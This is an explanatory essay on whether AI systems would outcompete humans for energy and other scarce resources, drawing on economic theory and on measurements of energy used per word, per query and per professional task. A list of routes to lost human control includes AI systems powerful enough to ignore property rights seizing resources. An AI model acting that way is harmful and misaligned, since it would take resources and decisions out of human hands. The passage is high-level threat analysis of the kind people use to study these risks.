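# Whether advanced AI would use resources far more efficiently than humans, and what that means for human control of the future

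## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI system that needs less energy, land and time than a person for the same work could outcompete people for those resources. Since at least the late 1990s some roboticists, philosophers and economists have warned that humans might lose their say over the long-run future in this way, even if nobody ever built a hostile machine. The worry centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every kind of work humans do, physical work included. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

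1. AI systems will produce more than humans do per unit of resource consumed.
2. Some of those resources stay scarce, however rich the economy becomes.
3. Scarce resources tend to move to whoever gets the most from them.
4. Control of the future follows control of resources.
5. So humans lose practical control of the future, unless something stops the process.

Practical control means humans' ability to decide, and later change, the direction civilisation takes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sums up much of the argument: if AI systems use land, energy and raw materials more efficiently than humans, economic pressure will pull those resources away from human uses.

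The steps in the argument need very different kinds of evidence. Whether machines will do more per joule than people is a question for engineers and physicists. It is hard to deny that some inputs will stay scarce over centuries, but in the nearer term output may be limited by a shortage of things that factories can make more of. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the bottleneck to be robots and compute (the stock of chips and the calculations they can perform). Markets tend to move scarce resources to their most productive user, but this depends on owners being free to sell and on governments not taxing or forbidding the sale.

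Whether using more resources would give AI control is a political question, and it is easy to assume the answer too quickly. A data centre that outbids a farm for a field gains the use of it, but if people hold the data centre's shares, they still own what the field earns. Human control then depends largely on how long that ownership would give people any real power.

### How the idea developed

The oldest part of the argument comes from Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman and economist, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food that land can yield. The additional people consume each gain, so most people stay near subsistence, the minimum needed to stay alive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* treats this as a fair account of economic life before the Industrial Revolution, when farmland was scarce and technology improved too slowly to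 make up for it. Then innovation outran population and wages rose. *The economics of transformative AI*, published on the forum LessWrong, adds that human labour had become the scarce input, and that its scarcity raised living standards in advanced countries to about 20 times their pre-industrial level. AI would end that scarcity, because a firm could add labour by starting another server farm.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already made a Malthusian argument in which robots, rather than additional people, compete for resources. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes the passage at length. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern placental mammals with slightly more effective metabolisms displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that robot industries competing for matter, energy and space would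 likewise push prices beyond what humans could afford. In the same passage, he offered the reply that governments could tax robot labour to keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. The analogy also doesn't account for the fact that people can own the robots they compete with, as the marsupials had no such control over their rivals.

Nick Bostrom developed the idea more carefully in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) on "multipolar" worlds, in which many AI systems compete and no single agent takes over. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom assumed cheap substitutes for human workers, light regulation and strong property rights. Under these conditions, wages fall to about the price of the machine substitute, possibly below subsistence, while all income goes to capital and humans who own capital become very rich. If new digital minds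 can draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until resources run short, as in Malthus, but much faster. Bostrom thought this shortage could be avoided by making parents pay for their offspring with their own money.

The economist Anton Korinek (2018) formally modelled the rivalry in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*. The model treats both humans and machines as entities that absorb resources to maintain themselves, supply labour, and grow or shrink in number according to what they absorb. Standard economics, by contrast, treats humans as agents and machines as objects. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek said in the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "but the basic economic function is the same." A second set of slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018),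 traced the danger to the scarcity of inputs that cannot be reproduced. Korinek also rejected the common reassurance that an economy will always need human customers, arguing that it could function with machines producing solely for machines.

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman considered a hypothetical AI that does the work of top professionals on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. Companies run entirely by AI would then drive out companies that rely on people for decisions, and economic growth would no longer depend on the number of humans. Shulman still expected people to be very rich, provided that states kept sharing some of the proceeds with them.

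### Marginal product, rent and comparative advantage

In a simple example, one worker harvests 10 crates a day from a field of fixed size. A second worker adds 8, because the first already works the best rows, and a third adds 5. The extra output from one more unit of an input is its marginal product, so with three workers, labour's marginal product is 5 crates. If the workers are interchangeable and the market is competitive, each earns 5 crates, because the landowner would lose only that much by letting any one of them go. The field is a fixed factor, meaning that investment cannot increase its supply. The workers take 15 of the 23 crates, and the landowner keeps the other 8 as rent, which is income that goes to the owner of a fixed factor.

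When a fourth worker arrives and adds 2 crates, output rises to 25, pay drops to 2 crates each, and rent rises to 17. The effect on the three people already in the field is the same whether the newcomer is a neighbour or a robot, but it depends heavily on whether they own the field.

JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of lecture slides, lists land, energy and raw materials among the inputs that nobody can reproduce, and classes compute and robots as reproducible but never free. Energy doesn't fit the first group perfectly, because people can capture more of it by building solar panels, even though the amount of sunlight reaching the Earth stays the same.

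A producer has a comparative advantage in making a good if it gives up less of other goods to do so than other producers would, even if it is worse at making everything. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on Noah Smith's economics blog Noahpinion, illustrates this with a hypothetical doctor. In the example, a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value by handling an appointment or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 with the same appointment. Using the compute for the appointment would mean giving up the more valuable engineering work, so the human keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much value.

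Comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but people often take it to prove more than that. Epoch AI points out that it is compatible with a wage too low to buy food. Smith makes an exception for cases where AI and humans draw on the same scarce input. Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but the city land and human care they needed had more profitable uses, and the horse population collapsed. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas argued that people avoid the same outcome only if customers value the human presence itself, so that replacing the person makes the product worth less.

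### Four meanings of "efficient"

"Efficiency" can mean output per unit of resource, such as work done per joule or per hectare, which is resource efficiency in the strict sense. It can also mean low upkeep, where upkeep is what a human or machine worker must consume to keep working. People sometimes use it to mean fast reproduction, or how quickly more workers of the same kind appear. In moral philosophy, it can mean wellbeing per unit of resource. An argument that starts with one of these meanings and ends with another is flawed.

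Suppose a person packs 10 crates a day and needs 2 units of energy to live, while a machine packs 40 crates and needs 10 units. Energy is the only cost, and crates serve as money. The machine packs four times as many crates as the person, but it packs only 4 per unit of energy while she packs 5. The machine's owner therefore can't pay more than 4 crates for a unit of energy without losing money. At that price, the person's energy costs 8 of the 10 crates she earns, so she can still support herself.

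Then an engineer halves the machine's consumption to 5 units. It still uses two and a half times as much energy as she does, but it now packs 8 crates per unit, and competition among machine owners can push the price of energy up to that level. At that price her upkeep costs 16 crates, but she still packs only 10, so she can no longer live on her work.

So the ratio of output to upkeep determines who gets a scarce input, not either one alone. Low upkeep is still useful in itself, because someone who needs only 2 units can live on a modest dividend or a small grant that wouldn't keep the machine running.

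The price reaches 8 only when there are enough machines to use up the energy on sale, which takes decades if machines multiply like people and perhaps months if factories make them quickly. Multiplying faster can even give the less efficient side a temporary advantage. The original 10-unit machine could spread across unclaimed energy long before the human population grew enough to use it. The number of software agents that can run is limited by the available hardware. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, using the most advanced models.

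Wellbeing per unit of resource is separate from the other measures. The packing machine may feel nothing, in which case it scores zero however many crates it packs, while a digital mind that did no work might score higher than any person. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "successor view", on which resources that pass from human to AI consumption can count as a gain in welfare. If AI agents multiply and humans stay within their biological limits, a planner who maximises total welfare would at some point choose to let the AI agents succeed humanity. That conclusion depends on a moral premise about whose welfare counts, which measurements of output per joule cannot establish.

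### Survival, prosperity and practical control

For most of modern history, people who had any of these three things had them together, so evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for the others. Kulveit and colleagues separate them. In what they call relative disempowerment, humans keep their wealth, and may grow richer through shares or state payments, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions and most activity becomes unrelated to what humans want. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich on paper. They compare people who cannot follow or influence the economy around them to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by a system they do not understand and kept alive only as long as that serves the farm's purpose.

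Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make wages collapse and most people vastly better off, since wages are only one source of income. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company with a commercial stake in automation, but their reasoning about prosperity is sound. It doesn't extend to control, because a person can live very well on dividends and have no influence over what the economy is building. Shulman expects people to stay rich provided that citizens keep some political influence or whoever is in charge chooses to be generous. In the first case, prosperity depends on humans keeping some control.

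Human control guarantees neither wealth nor survival. If humanity banned AGI outright, it might keep control but give up the wealth, and people in full command of their civilisation could still destroy it with their own weapons. More human control also doesn't automatically lead to a better future. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) notes that whether the future improves depends on whose values gain influence and how well they represent everyone else's interests.

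### Five routes from efficiency to lost control

- Cheap machine labour pushes wages below human upkeep, and people lose both their income and the bargaining power that came from being needed.
- People live off capital and land instead, but their share of what there is to own shrinks as AI systems, or a handful of humans, accumulate faster.
- Firms and governments that delegate decisions to AI outperform those that do not, until people no longer make the choices that matter and could not easily take them back.
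- AI systems powerful enough to disregard human property rights seize the resources they can use.
- Humans, or the institutions they leave in charge, accept that AI minds have a moral claim to resources and hand them over.

These routes do not all depend on the same kind of efficiency. The wage route requires machines that do human work for less than it costs to keep a human alive, but delegation does not. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that there is pressure to hand decisions to AI agents because they can work around the clock, run as many copies in parallel and process information much faster than people. A system could do all of this while using a hundred times as much power as a human brain. Evidence that AI uses more energy than a person for the same task would therefore greatly weaken the case for the wage route, at least until the hardware improved, but would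 hardly affect the case for delegation.

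## Energy used by people and AI systems for the same mental work

To outcompete people for energy, AI systems have to produce more per joule than people do. Researchers have compared the energy each uses for writing, office work and programming, where both can now produce similar output. A watt is one joule per second, so the energy a task takes is power multiplied by time. A server that draws 1,400 watts uses less energy than a 100-watt human body if it finishes the same task more than 14 times as fast.

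In some published comparisons, AI uses thousands of times less energy than a person, and in others dozens of times more. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers chose to count.

### What to count

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, puts the power use of the human brain at about 20 watts and that of the whole body at about 100. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (2025) uses a world average for the body of 2.9 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 120 watts.

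The 20-watt figure covers only the brain, which needs a body that depends on farms, homes, roads and hospitals. Humanity uses roughly 600 exajoules of energy a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), or about 2.4 kilowatts for each of some eight billion people. *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure for the United States of 88,200 kilowatt-hours per person per year, or about 10 kilowatts.

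Ren and colleagues defend the wider count by arguing that an employer in effect rents part of a person's life and pays a salary that supports all of it. But a writer who loses her job to a machine still heats her home, so total consumption rises by whatever the machine uses. That is a serious objection if the aim is to work out AI's effect on the environment. It matters less where people and machines compete for energy, because a worker has to pay for her upkeep out of what she earns. Upkeep includes more than food, so it takes more energy than the body figure, but less than the society-wide figure of 2.4 kilowatts, which includes holidays, armies and much else that nobody needs in order to keep working.

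The narrowest count of an AI system's energy use includes only the chips that run the model, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, metered a whole server and found that its two GPUs drew only 55 to 59% of the power. Other processors, memory, fans and losses in the power supply accounted for the rest. The data centre also uses energy for cooling and power delivery. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, add roughly 5 to 40% for this, and another 31% for networking, spare machines and uneven demand. Making the hardware takes energy too, but good figures are scarce, so Ren and colleagues doubled the carbon and water footprint of running the model to cover it. The comparisons below mostly leave out the energy of training a model or raising a person.

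The energy in people's food isn't quite comparable to the electricity servers use either, because a coal or gas plant burns two or three joules of fuel to deliver one joule of electricity. The 2.4-kilowatt average mostly counts the fuel, so comparing it with a server's electricity use makes the server look somewhat more efficient than it is.

### Energy per word

People converse at a median of about 200 words a minute. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by that rate and gets about 6 joules per word. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Olin-Ammentorp assumes two tokens per word. Under that assumption, 12 language models from a public benchmark used clearly less energy per word than the brain of a person speaking.

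AI systems' advantage depends on batching, which means processing many requests together, whereas a brain is efficient while handling one conversation at a time. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's billions of numerical parameters from memory. Moving them takes a lot of energy, and with a single request the chip does very little arithmetic with each parameter before fetching the next. If 20 requests arrive together, the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it 20 times. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as m + k/b, where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy for loading the model, and m is the energy that each request adds. The loading energy per token therefore shrinks as the batch grows, until m is nearly all that remains. However, larger batches take up more memory and make each user wait longer between tokens.

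The energy a model uses per word depends on how busy its server is. Luo and colleagues measured this on a server running Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters. At two tokens per word, their figures come to 5.9 joules per word when one request arrived each second, about the same as a speaking brain. At 16 requests a second, the server used 1.8 joules per word, about a third as much as the brain. When the same model worked through maths problems one at a time, it used about 60 joules per word, or about ten times as much as the brain.

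This kind of efficiency favours large numbers of identical systems. A thousand AI agents running the same model in the same data centre can share the energy used to load the model, unlike a robot that works alone with its own computer.

Olin-Ammentorp also compared the energy used per operation, with a different result. If each signal across a synapse counts as one multiplication, the brain performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion operations per joule, and most of the 170 AI chips surveyed performed fewer than 3.5 trillion. The two results are compatible because language models need far fewer operations per word. On the lower estimate, a brain performs about 20 trillion operations in the third of a second it takes to say a word, whereas a model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 0.3 trillion to produce two tokens. Most of the brain's activity in that time serves other functions, such as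 seeing and keeping the body alive.

Speech is also the fastest way people produce words. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a writer produces 300 words an hour, a speed taken from a magazine's account of Mark Twain's output. It counts a share of a resident's entire carbon footprint as the writer's emissions, and finds that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon per page.

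Ren and colleagues used the same writing speed but also compared energy use. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, used about 0.02 kilowatt-hours to write a 500-word page, including data-centre overhead. Counting only electricity at home, an American writer used 0.85 kilowatt-hours, or 44 times as much, and an Indian writer used 3.4 times as much as the model. The model still uses less energy if only the writer's brain is counted, which at 20 watts would use 0.033 kilowatt-hours in the 1.67 hours the page takes. That is less than twice the model's use, so a brain that wrote twice as fast would use less energy than the model. Neither study assessed whether the AI's pages were as good as the human ones.

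### Energy per question

In February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI had "probably" caught up with humans in the energy needed to answer a question, leaving training aside (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He had earlier put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. Garland and Heneghan list similar disclosures of 0.24 watt-hours for Google's median Gemini text prompt and a median of 0.31 from Microsoft Research. Altman's figure is about 1,200 joules, which a brain uses in a minute and the whole body in 12 seconds. So Altman is right about any question that would take a person longer than that, as long as the AI's answer is as good.

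The electricity used by a typical query is a poor guide to total use. In Garland and Heneghan's model of AI use at Australian universities, the most demanding 10% of requests use about 60% of the electricity. For example, if nine requests use 0.3 watt-hours each and a tenth uses 4, the tenth accounts for about 60% of the energy, and the average is more than double the typical figure. One question can also trigger several hidden calls to the model. Because of these two effects, multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts underestimates present electricity use by a factor of about 3.4. These results are modelled, and AI companies rarely publish the data needed to check them.

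Some of the requests that use the most energy go to reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *Greening GenAI*, a paper on AI in higher education, gives about 0.43 watt-hours for a prompt to GPT-4o and more than 33 watt-hours for some prompts to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. A human body uses 33 watt-hours in about 20 minutes.

### Energy per professional task

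Employers pay for finished work rather than for words or answers. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, measured the energy that AI systems used on 220 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI built from real professional work. The tasks include five from each of 44 occupations, such as accountants, nurses, lawyers and mechanical engineers. Each task consists of a request and source files, and the result must be a product such as a report, a spreadsheet or code. Human experts had already done every task without AI, and the researchers knew how long each one took.

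Another AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared unlabeled work from the AI system and the expert, and chose one or declared a tie. If the AI system won or tied, the researchers credited it with the task's full value, set at the expert's hours multiplied by the median wage for the occupation. If it lost, they credited it with nothing, even if the work was useful. They counted the energy used in every attempt, including failures. Their main measure, net value per joule, is the credited value minus the cost of running the AI, divided by the energy used. They then weighted the results to reflect the size of each sector and occupation in the US economy.

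Of the five models tested, GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed best. On an average task, it produced $74.19 of credited value, cost $1.92 to run, saved 1.64 hours of expert time and used 0.430 megajoules (MJ) of energy, about as much as a laptop uses in four hours. Success rates by field ranged from 96% in personal care and service, which includes tasks such as planning travel itineraries, to 28% in healthcare.

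Whether the machine is more efficient than the expert depends on how much of the person's energy use is counted. In 1.64 hours, a person's brain uses about 0.12 MJ, and the machine needs more than three times as much. The whole body uses 0.59 MJ, and the machine uses 27% less than that. At the world average energy use of 2.4 kilowatts per person, the total is 14 MJ, about 33 times as much as the machine uses.

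The machine's lead over the body may disappear once all the energy it uses is counted. Zeinali and colleagues metered GPUs, processors and memory, but not fans, power supplies or cooling. In the server that Luo and colleagues measured, the unmetered parts drew 12 to 20% of the power, depending on the work. Ren and colleagues assumed an efficient American data centre that adds 17% for cooling and power delivery. If both figures apply here, the machine's total rises to between 0.57 and 0.63 MJ, about level with the body. Including manufacturing would raise it further, but the body's figure also leaves out the energy used to grow, transport and cook food. All these corrections are far too small to close the gap with the society-wide figure.

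The table makes the same comparison in hours of expert work per megajoule, which shows how much the result depends on the model and hardware. The figures for people are the hours one megajoule can sustain a person, and the figures for machines are the hours of expert work it saves.

| Person or system | Hours per MJ |
|---|---|
| Human brain alone (20 W) | 13.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B on one Nvidia B200 chip | 11.7 |
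| Gemma 4 31B on eight Nvidia H100s | 10.9 |
| GLM 5.2 on eight Nvidia H200s | 3.8 |
| Human body (100 W) | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B on eight Nvidia H100s | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B on one AMD MI350X | 1.3 |
| Person at world average energy use (2.4 kW) | 0.12 |

Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google, comes close to the brain's energy efficiency but produced only 56% as much credited value as GLM 5.2. A model that fails more often can still score well per joule if each attempt uses little energy, but someone still has to do the work it failed at.

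GLM 5.2 did much worse against a second group of experts, who did the tasks with help from Anthropic's Claude models. They took about 23% less time than the experts working without AI, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work only about half as often. Net value fell from $168 to $50 per MJ, and the time saved fell to 0.58 hours per task. A human body uses 0.21 MJ in that time, half of what the machine used per task. Where professionals already work with AI, replacing them entirely with this model would take more energy than their bodies use, though still far less than their share of society's energy use. The calculation leaves out the energy used by the AI that helped the experts.

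The AI judge is another source of doubt. Human experts who reviewed 32 of its comparisons agreed with it on 23 (72%). That may be about as good as people manage, since humans agreed with one another 65% of the time in an earlier study of similar judgements. But GLM 5.2 needs to save 1.19 hours per task to match the human body, so its lead would disappear if the judge overstated the time saved by about 37%. Resampling the tasks many times also gave a 95% range of 2.9 to 5.0 hours saved per MJ, with the low end barely above the body's 2.8. Given these uncertainties, the comparison with the body is close to a draw.

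### Programming and long agent tasks

Some evidence on programming points the other way. In a 2025 comparison based on problems from public programming platforms, coding with a language model's help used 20 to 44 times as much energy as coding by hand. This ratio depends heavily on which energy is counted for the human. If the comparison counted only a 30-watt laptop, adding the programmer's body would cut the ratio to between 5 and 10. Using the world average of 2.4 kilowatts per person instead would reverse it, with the AI using a quarter to a half as much energy as the human. A comparison that counted only the laptop would show that AI adds a lot to a programmer's electricity use, but not that a programmer needs less energy than an AI.

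Stronger evidence against AI's efficiency comes from agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, running tools and checking results as they go. Luo and colleagues ran an agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and measured about 3 MJ per task for the whole server. That is more than 50 times what the same model used on an ordinary maths problem, and about 2,400 times Altman's figure for an average query. A human body takes more than eight hours to use 3 MJ, so by that measure the agent uses less energy only if the fix would take a person longer than a working day. Measured against the world average energy use of 2.4 kilowatts per person, the agent uses less energy on any fix that would take a person more than 21 minutes.

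Agents use so much energy partly because they reprocess a growing record of their work, and partly because the server keeps drawing power while they wait for tests to run. This agent also ran alone, so no other requests shared the energy needed to load the model. It used 63 times as much energy per token as the same server did when busy with many users. A commercial service would batch agents' requests, as Zeinali and colleagues did with 20 tasks at a time, so a large provider would probably need well under 3 MJ for the same work.

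Failed attempts add to the cost. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, give a formula for energy per completed task, in which p is the share of attempts that succeed:

energy per completed task = energy of a successful attempt + energy of a failed attempt × (1 − p)/p

Energy per completed task includes the energy used in failed attempts. If half the attempts succeed, there is one failure to count for each success, and if a quarter succeed, there are three. Abkin and colleagues used this measure to test quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely. Across 29 coding and data tasks, storing them in 4 bits rather than 8 reduced energy per token by 6 to 16% on average. But on some tasks the smaller version made more errors or repeated work it had already done, and in the worst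 case it used 3.5 times as much energy per completed task. Most benchmarks report energy per token, so they can show a saving even when completing the task takes more energy.

*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared direct queries with teams of one, two and four agents on five kinds of software task, and found that energy use generally rose with the complexity of the setup. Token use also varies widely between tasks. In *AgentDecarbonizer*, Yan, Li and Liu (2026) ran 60 agent tasks, which used between 52,000 and 8.4 million tokens each. An average for "an agent task" therefore means little without a description of the task.

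### From present systems to future ones

These measurements show that for some paid desk work, AI systems already use about as much energy as a human body or less, so the first step of the efficiency argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough in hardware. But the studies cover a narrow range of work. Half the tasks in *Joules-to-GDP* took an expert less than about two and a half hours, and all of them produced a digital file. None of the studies covers projects that last for months or physical work, which AGI as defined here would also have to do. To measure energy use, the researchers had to run the models on their own machines, so they used models with downloadable weights. The strongest commercial systems may perform quite differently.

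It is also hard to tell from present figures whether energy per task will rise or fall. Better chips and larger batches lower energy per token, but more capable systems often use more tokens. When Luo and colleagues switched on extended thinking, energy per token barely changed, but the model wrote 21 to 75% more tokens per problem. If future systems gain much of their ability by thinking for longer, they could use more energy per task even as hardware improves.

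Present systems are also weak evidence of what engineers could achieve if energy were scarce, because operators have little reason to save it. Zeinali and colleagues found that eight H100 chips used more than three times as much energy as one, but finished only 22% sooner and produced nearly the same output. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity that GLM 5.2 used on a task costs about one cent, out of a total running cost of $1.92.

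For the same reason, an employer choosing between the machine and the expert today need not compare their energy use. Electricity would have to cost about $600 per kilowatt-hour to cancel the $72 of net value that GLM 5.2 produced per task. If food energy cost as much, one person's food would cost more than $1,700 a day, so a rise in energy prices large enough to make the machine unprofitable would also make food unaffordable for the expert.

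## Costs of learning, copying and working time

Most of the energy comparisons so far began with a trained model and a grown adult, but producing either one takes energy too. AI systems have an advantage here that doesn't depend on better chips, because developers can train a model once and then copy it using almost no energy, while parents and teachers must raise and teach each person separately. According to Epoch AI, a company may train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, but each running copy needs only a few dozen.

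### Spreading the cost of training

The same formula gives the energy behind an hour of work for a person or a model:

energy per working hour = (training energy ÷ total hours worked by all copies) + running power

An hour of work here means the amount a person does in an hour, however long a machine takes to do it. At 100 watts, a human body uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in its first 20 years, though the actual figure is a little lower because small children use less than 100 watts. If the person then works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, or 80,000 hours in all, this energy adds 219 watt-hours to each hour of work. People can't be copied, so each additional worker takes about another 17.5 MWh to raise.

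Training a leading model takes far more energy, but one training run serves many copies. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) to train. Epoch AI multiplied 246 million hours of chip time by a maximum of 700 watts per chip, roughly doubled the result to cover other hardware, and added 20% for cooling and power delivery. It then took three-quarters of that total because chips rarely draw full power. The number of chip-hours is uncertain because it is based on vague public statements from xAI.

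Training Grok 4 took 310 GWh, while a person's upbringing takes 219 watt-hours for each hour she later works. Once Grok 4's copies have done about 1.4 billion hours of work in total, their training energy per hour falls below that figure. A service with a billion users would reach that total after 85 minutes of useful work per user.

Besides the final training run, companies developing a model run experiments, generate data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. If energy use is proportional to spending, developing a model like Grok 4 takes four to ten times as much energy as the final run. Its copies must then work 6 to 15 billion hours for its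 development to take as little energy per hour of work as a person's upbringing. This probably overstates the energy used, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs. But newer models may need more energy than Grok 4. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, finds that the power required to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year.

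Development still accounts for a large share of the compute and energy AI uses, even though it is spread over so many hours of work. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and running models for roughly a billion users. Ostrovsky estimates that a short message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of development, which is about twice what companies report for running a typical query.

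Extra training can reduce the compute needed to run a model. In distillation, for example, developers use a large model's output to train a smaller one that does nearly as well. Epoch AI models this trade-off by treating output as proportional to I × T^c, where I is the compute spent on running the model, T is the compute spent on training it, and c measures how much running compute the extra training saves. Epoch AI's earlier work puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

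If c is exactly 1, output depends on I × T, and doubling both quadruples output. Reaching a given output takes the least compute when training and running use equal amounts, because two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Developers with more work for their models would therefore train them more, and four times the work would need only twice the compute. The trade-off usually holds only across a few factors of ten, so these savings eventually run out. People have a weaker version of the same advantage, because a discovery made once can help everyone but each student still has to learn it.

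### The cost of raising a person

At a summit in India in February 2026, an interviewer asked Altman about AI's electricity use. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," Altman replied, as reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez. He counted 20 years of life, the food eaten in that time, and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived.

Including evolution in the comparison doesn't favour either side, because language models learn from text that people wrote and so depend on the same ancestors. Anyone who counts human history among the resources needed to produce a person has to count it for a model too.

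A more serious problem is that people do not raise children to produce workers. Feeding children is part of what an economy is for, and it would be worth doing even if they never took jobs. Replacing an adult with an AI system also can't recover the energy used to raise her, so that energy is irrelevant to the interviewer's question about AI's effect on electricity demand.

Children need food whatever their parents' reasons for having them, so raising them adds to the energy people need when they compete with machines for a scarce supply. For a generation of workers to replace itself from its own earnings, wages have to cover the cost of raising children as well as the workers' own upkeep. A company trains a new model only if it expects customers to repay the cost, but parents don't charge employers for raising a future worker. People can therefore keep working for wages too low to repay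 the cost of their upbringing, as long as parents can afford to cover that cost themselves.

How the energy used to train an AI compares with the energy used to raise a child depends on which of the child's energy uses are counted. Counting only what the body uses, Grok 4's training took as much energy as 17,700 childhoods. Ostrovsky compares it with the energy that a town of 4,000 Americans uses for all purposes in a year. At that rate of use per person, the training equals about 200 American childhoods.

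### How much experience people and models need

People learn language from far fewer words than large language models do. *Baby Scale* (2026) estimates that a child's early experience contains 10 million to 100 million words, while a large language model's training data contains 1 trillion to 10 trillion, at least 10,000 times as many. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) found that models trained on amounts closer to a child's, 100 million words or fewer, did not consistently reach human level on any test of grammar, although the human scores came from adults.

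*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Frank's model treats each word as a bucket. Each time a child hears the word, a drop falls in, and the child learns the word when the bucket is full. If every drop were the same size, doubling a child's age would double the odds of her being able to say a given word. Frank fitted the model to records of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and found that doubling age raised the odds more than a thousandfold. The drops get bigger as children grow, so a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from one trip to the zoo.

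Frank also trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their gains from additional words did not accelerate. The comparison relies on parents' reports of what their children could say, and it may not hold for much larger models, which can learn from a few examples in a prompt. The difference in the number of words also makes models look like less efficient learners than they are, since a child who has heard 30 million words knows one or two languages and no law or chemistry.

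The training total already includes the energy used to process text, so the need for more text shouldn't be counted separately. That need becomes a handicap when examples are scarce, as with a firm's unwritten procedures or a rare manual skill.

Recent systems have become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks from little experience. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. People could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored up to 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. At its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain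 ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. It also cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

Astra needed less experience than people did, but almost certainly far more energy. That run cost $17,332, enough to pay ARC Prize's human testers, bonuses included, to play nearly a thousand games. If electricity made up about half a percent of the cost, as it did for GLM 5.2 in *Joules-to-GDP*, the run used roughly 1,000 kilowatt-hours. A human brain would use that much energy over about 300,000 of these games, at ten minutes each. Even if the energy estimate is ten times too high, the brain is still far more energy-efficient on this test.

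### Learning on the job

People learn while they work, but a language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. Training the model further on new material can overwrite what it already knows. This problem is called "catastrophic forgetting", and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* traces it back more than 35 years. Olin-Ammentorp says that the brain avoids it by changing only the regions involved in an experience, and that nobody has found an equally selective and efficient way to update a large language model.

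Developers can work around this by leaving the parameters alone and saving lessons in a separate store, which the agent consults later. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents could learn from the ordinary feedback from their work alone, and that the stored lessons also helped other models. An organisation can therefore copy one agent's lessons to all its agents, while a human expert has to spend time teaching each colleague.

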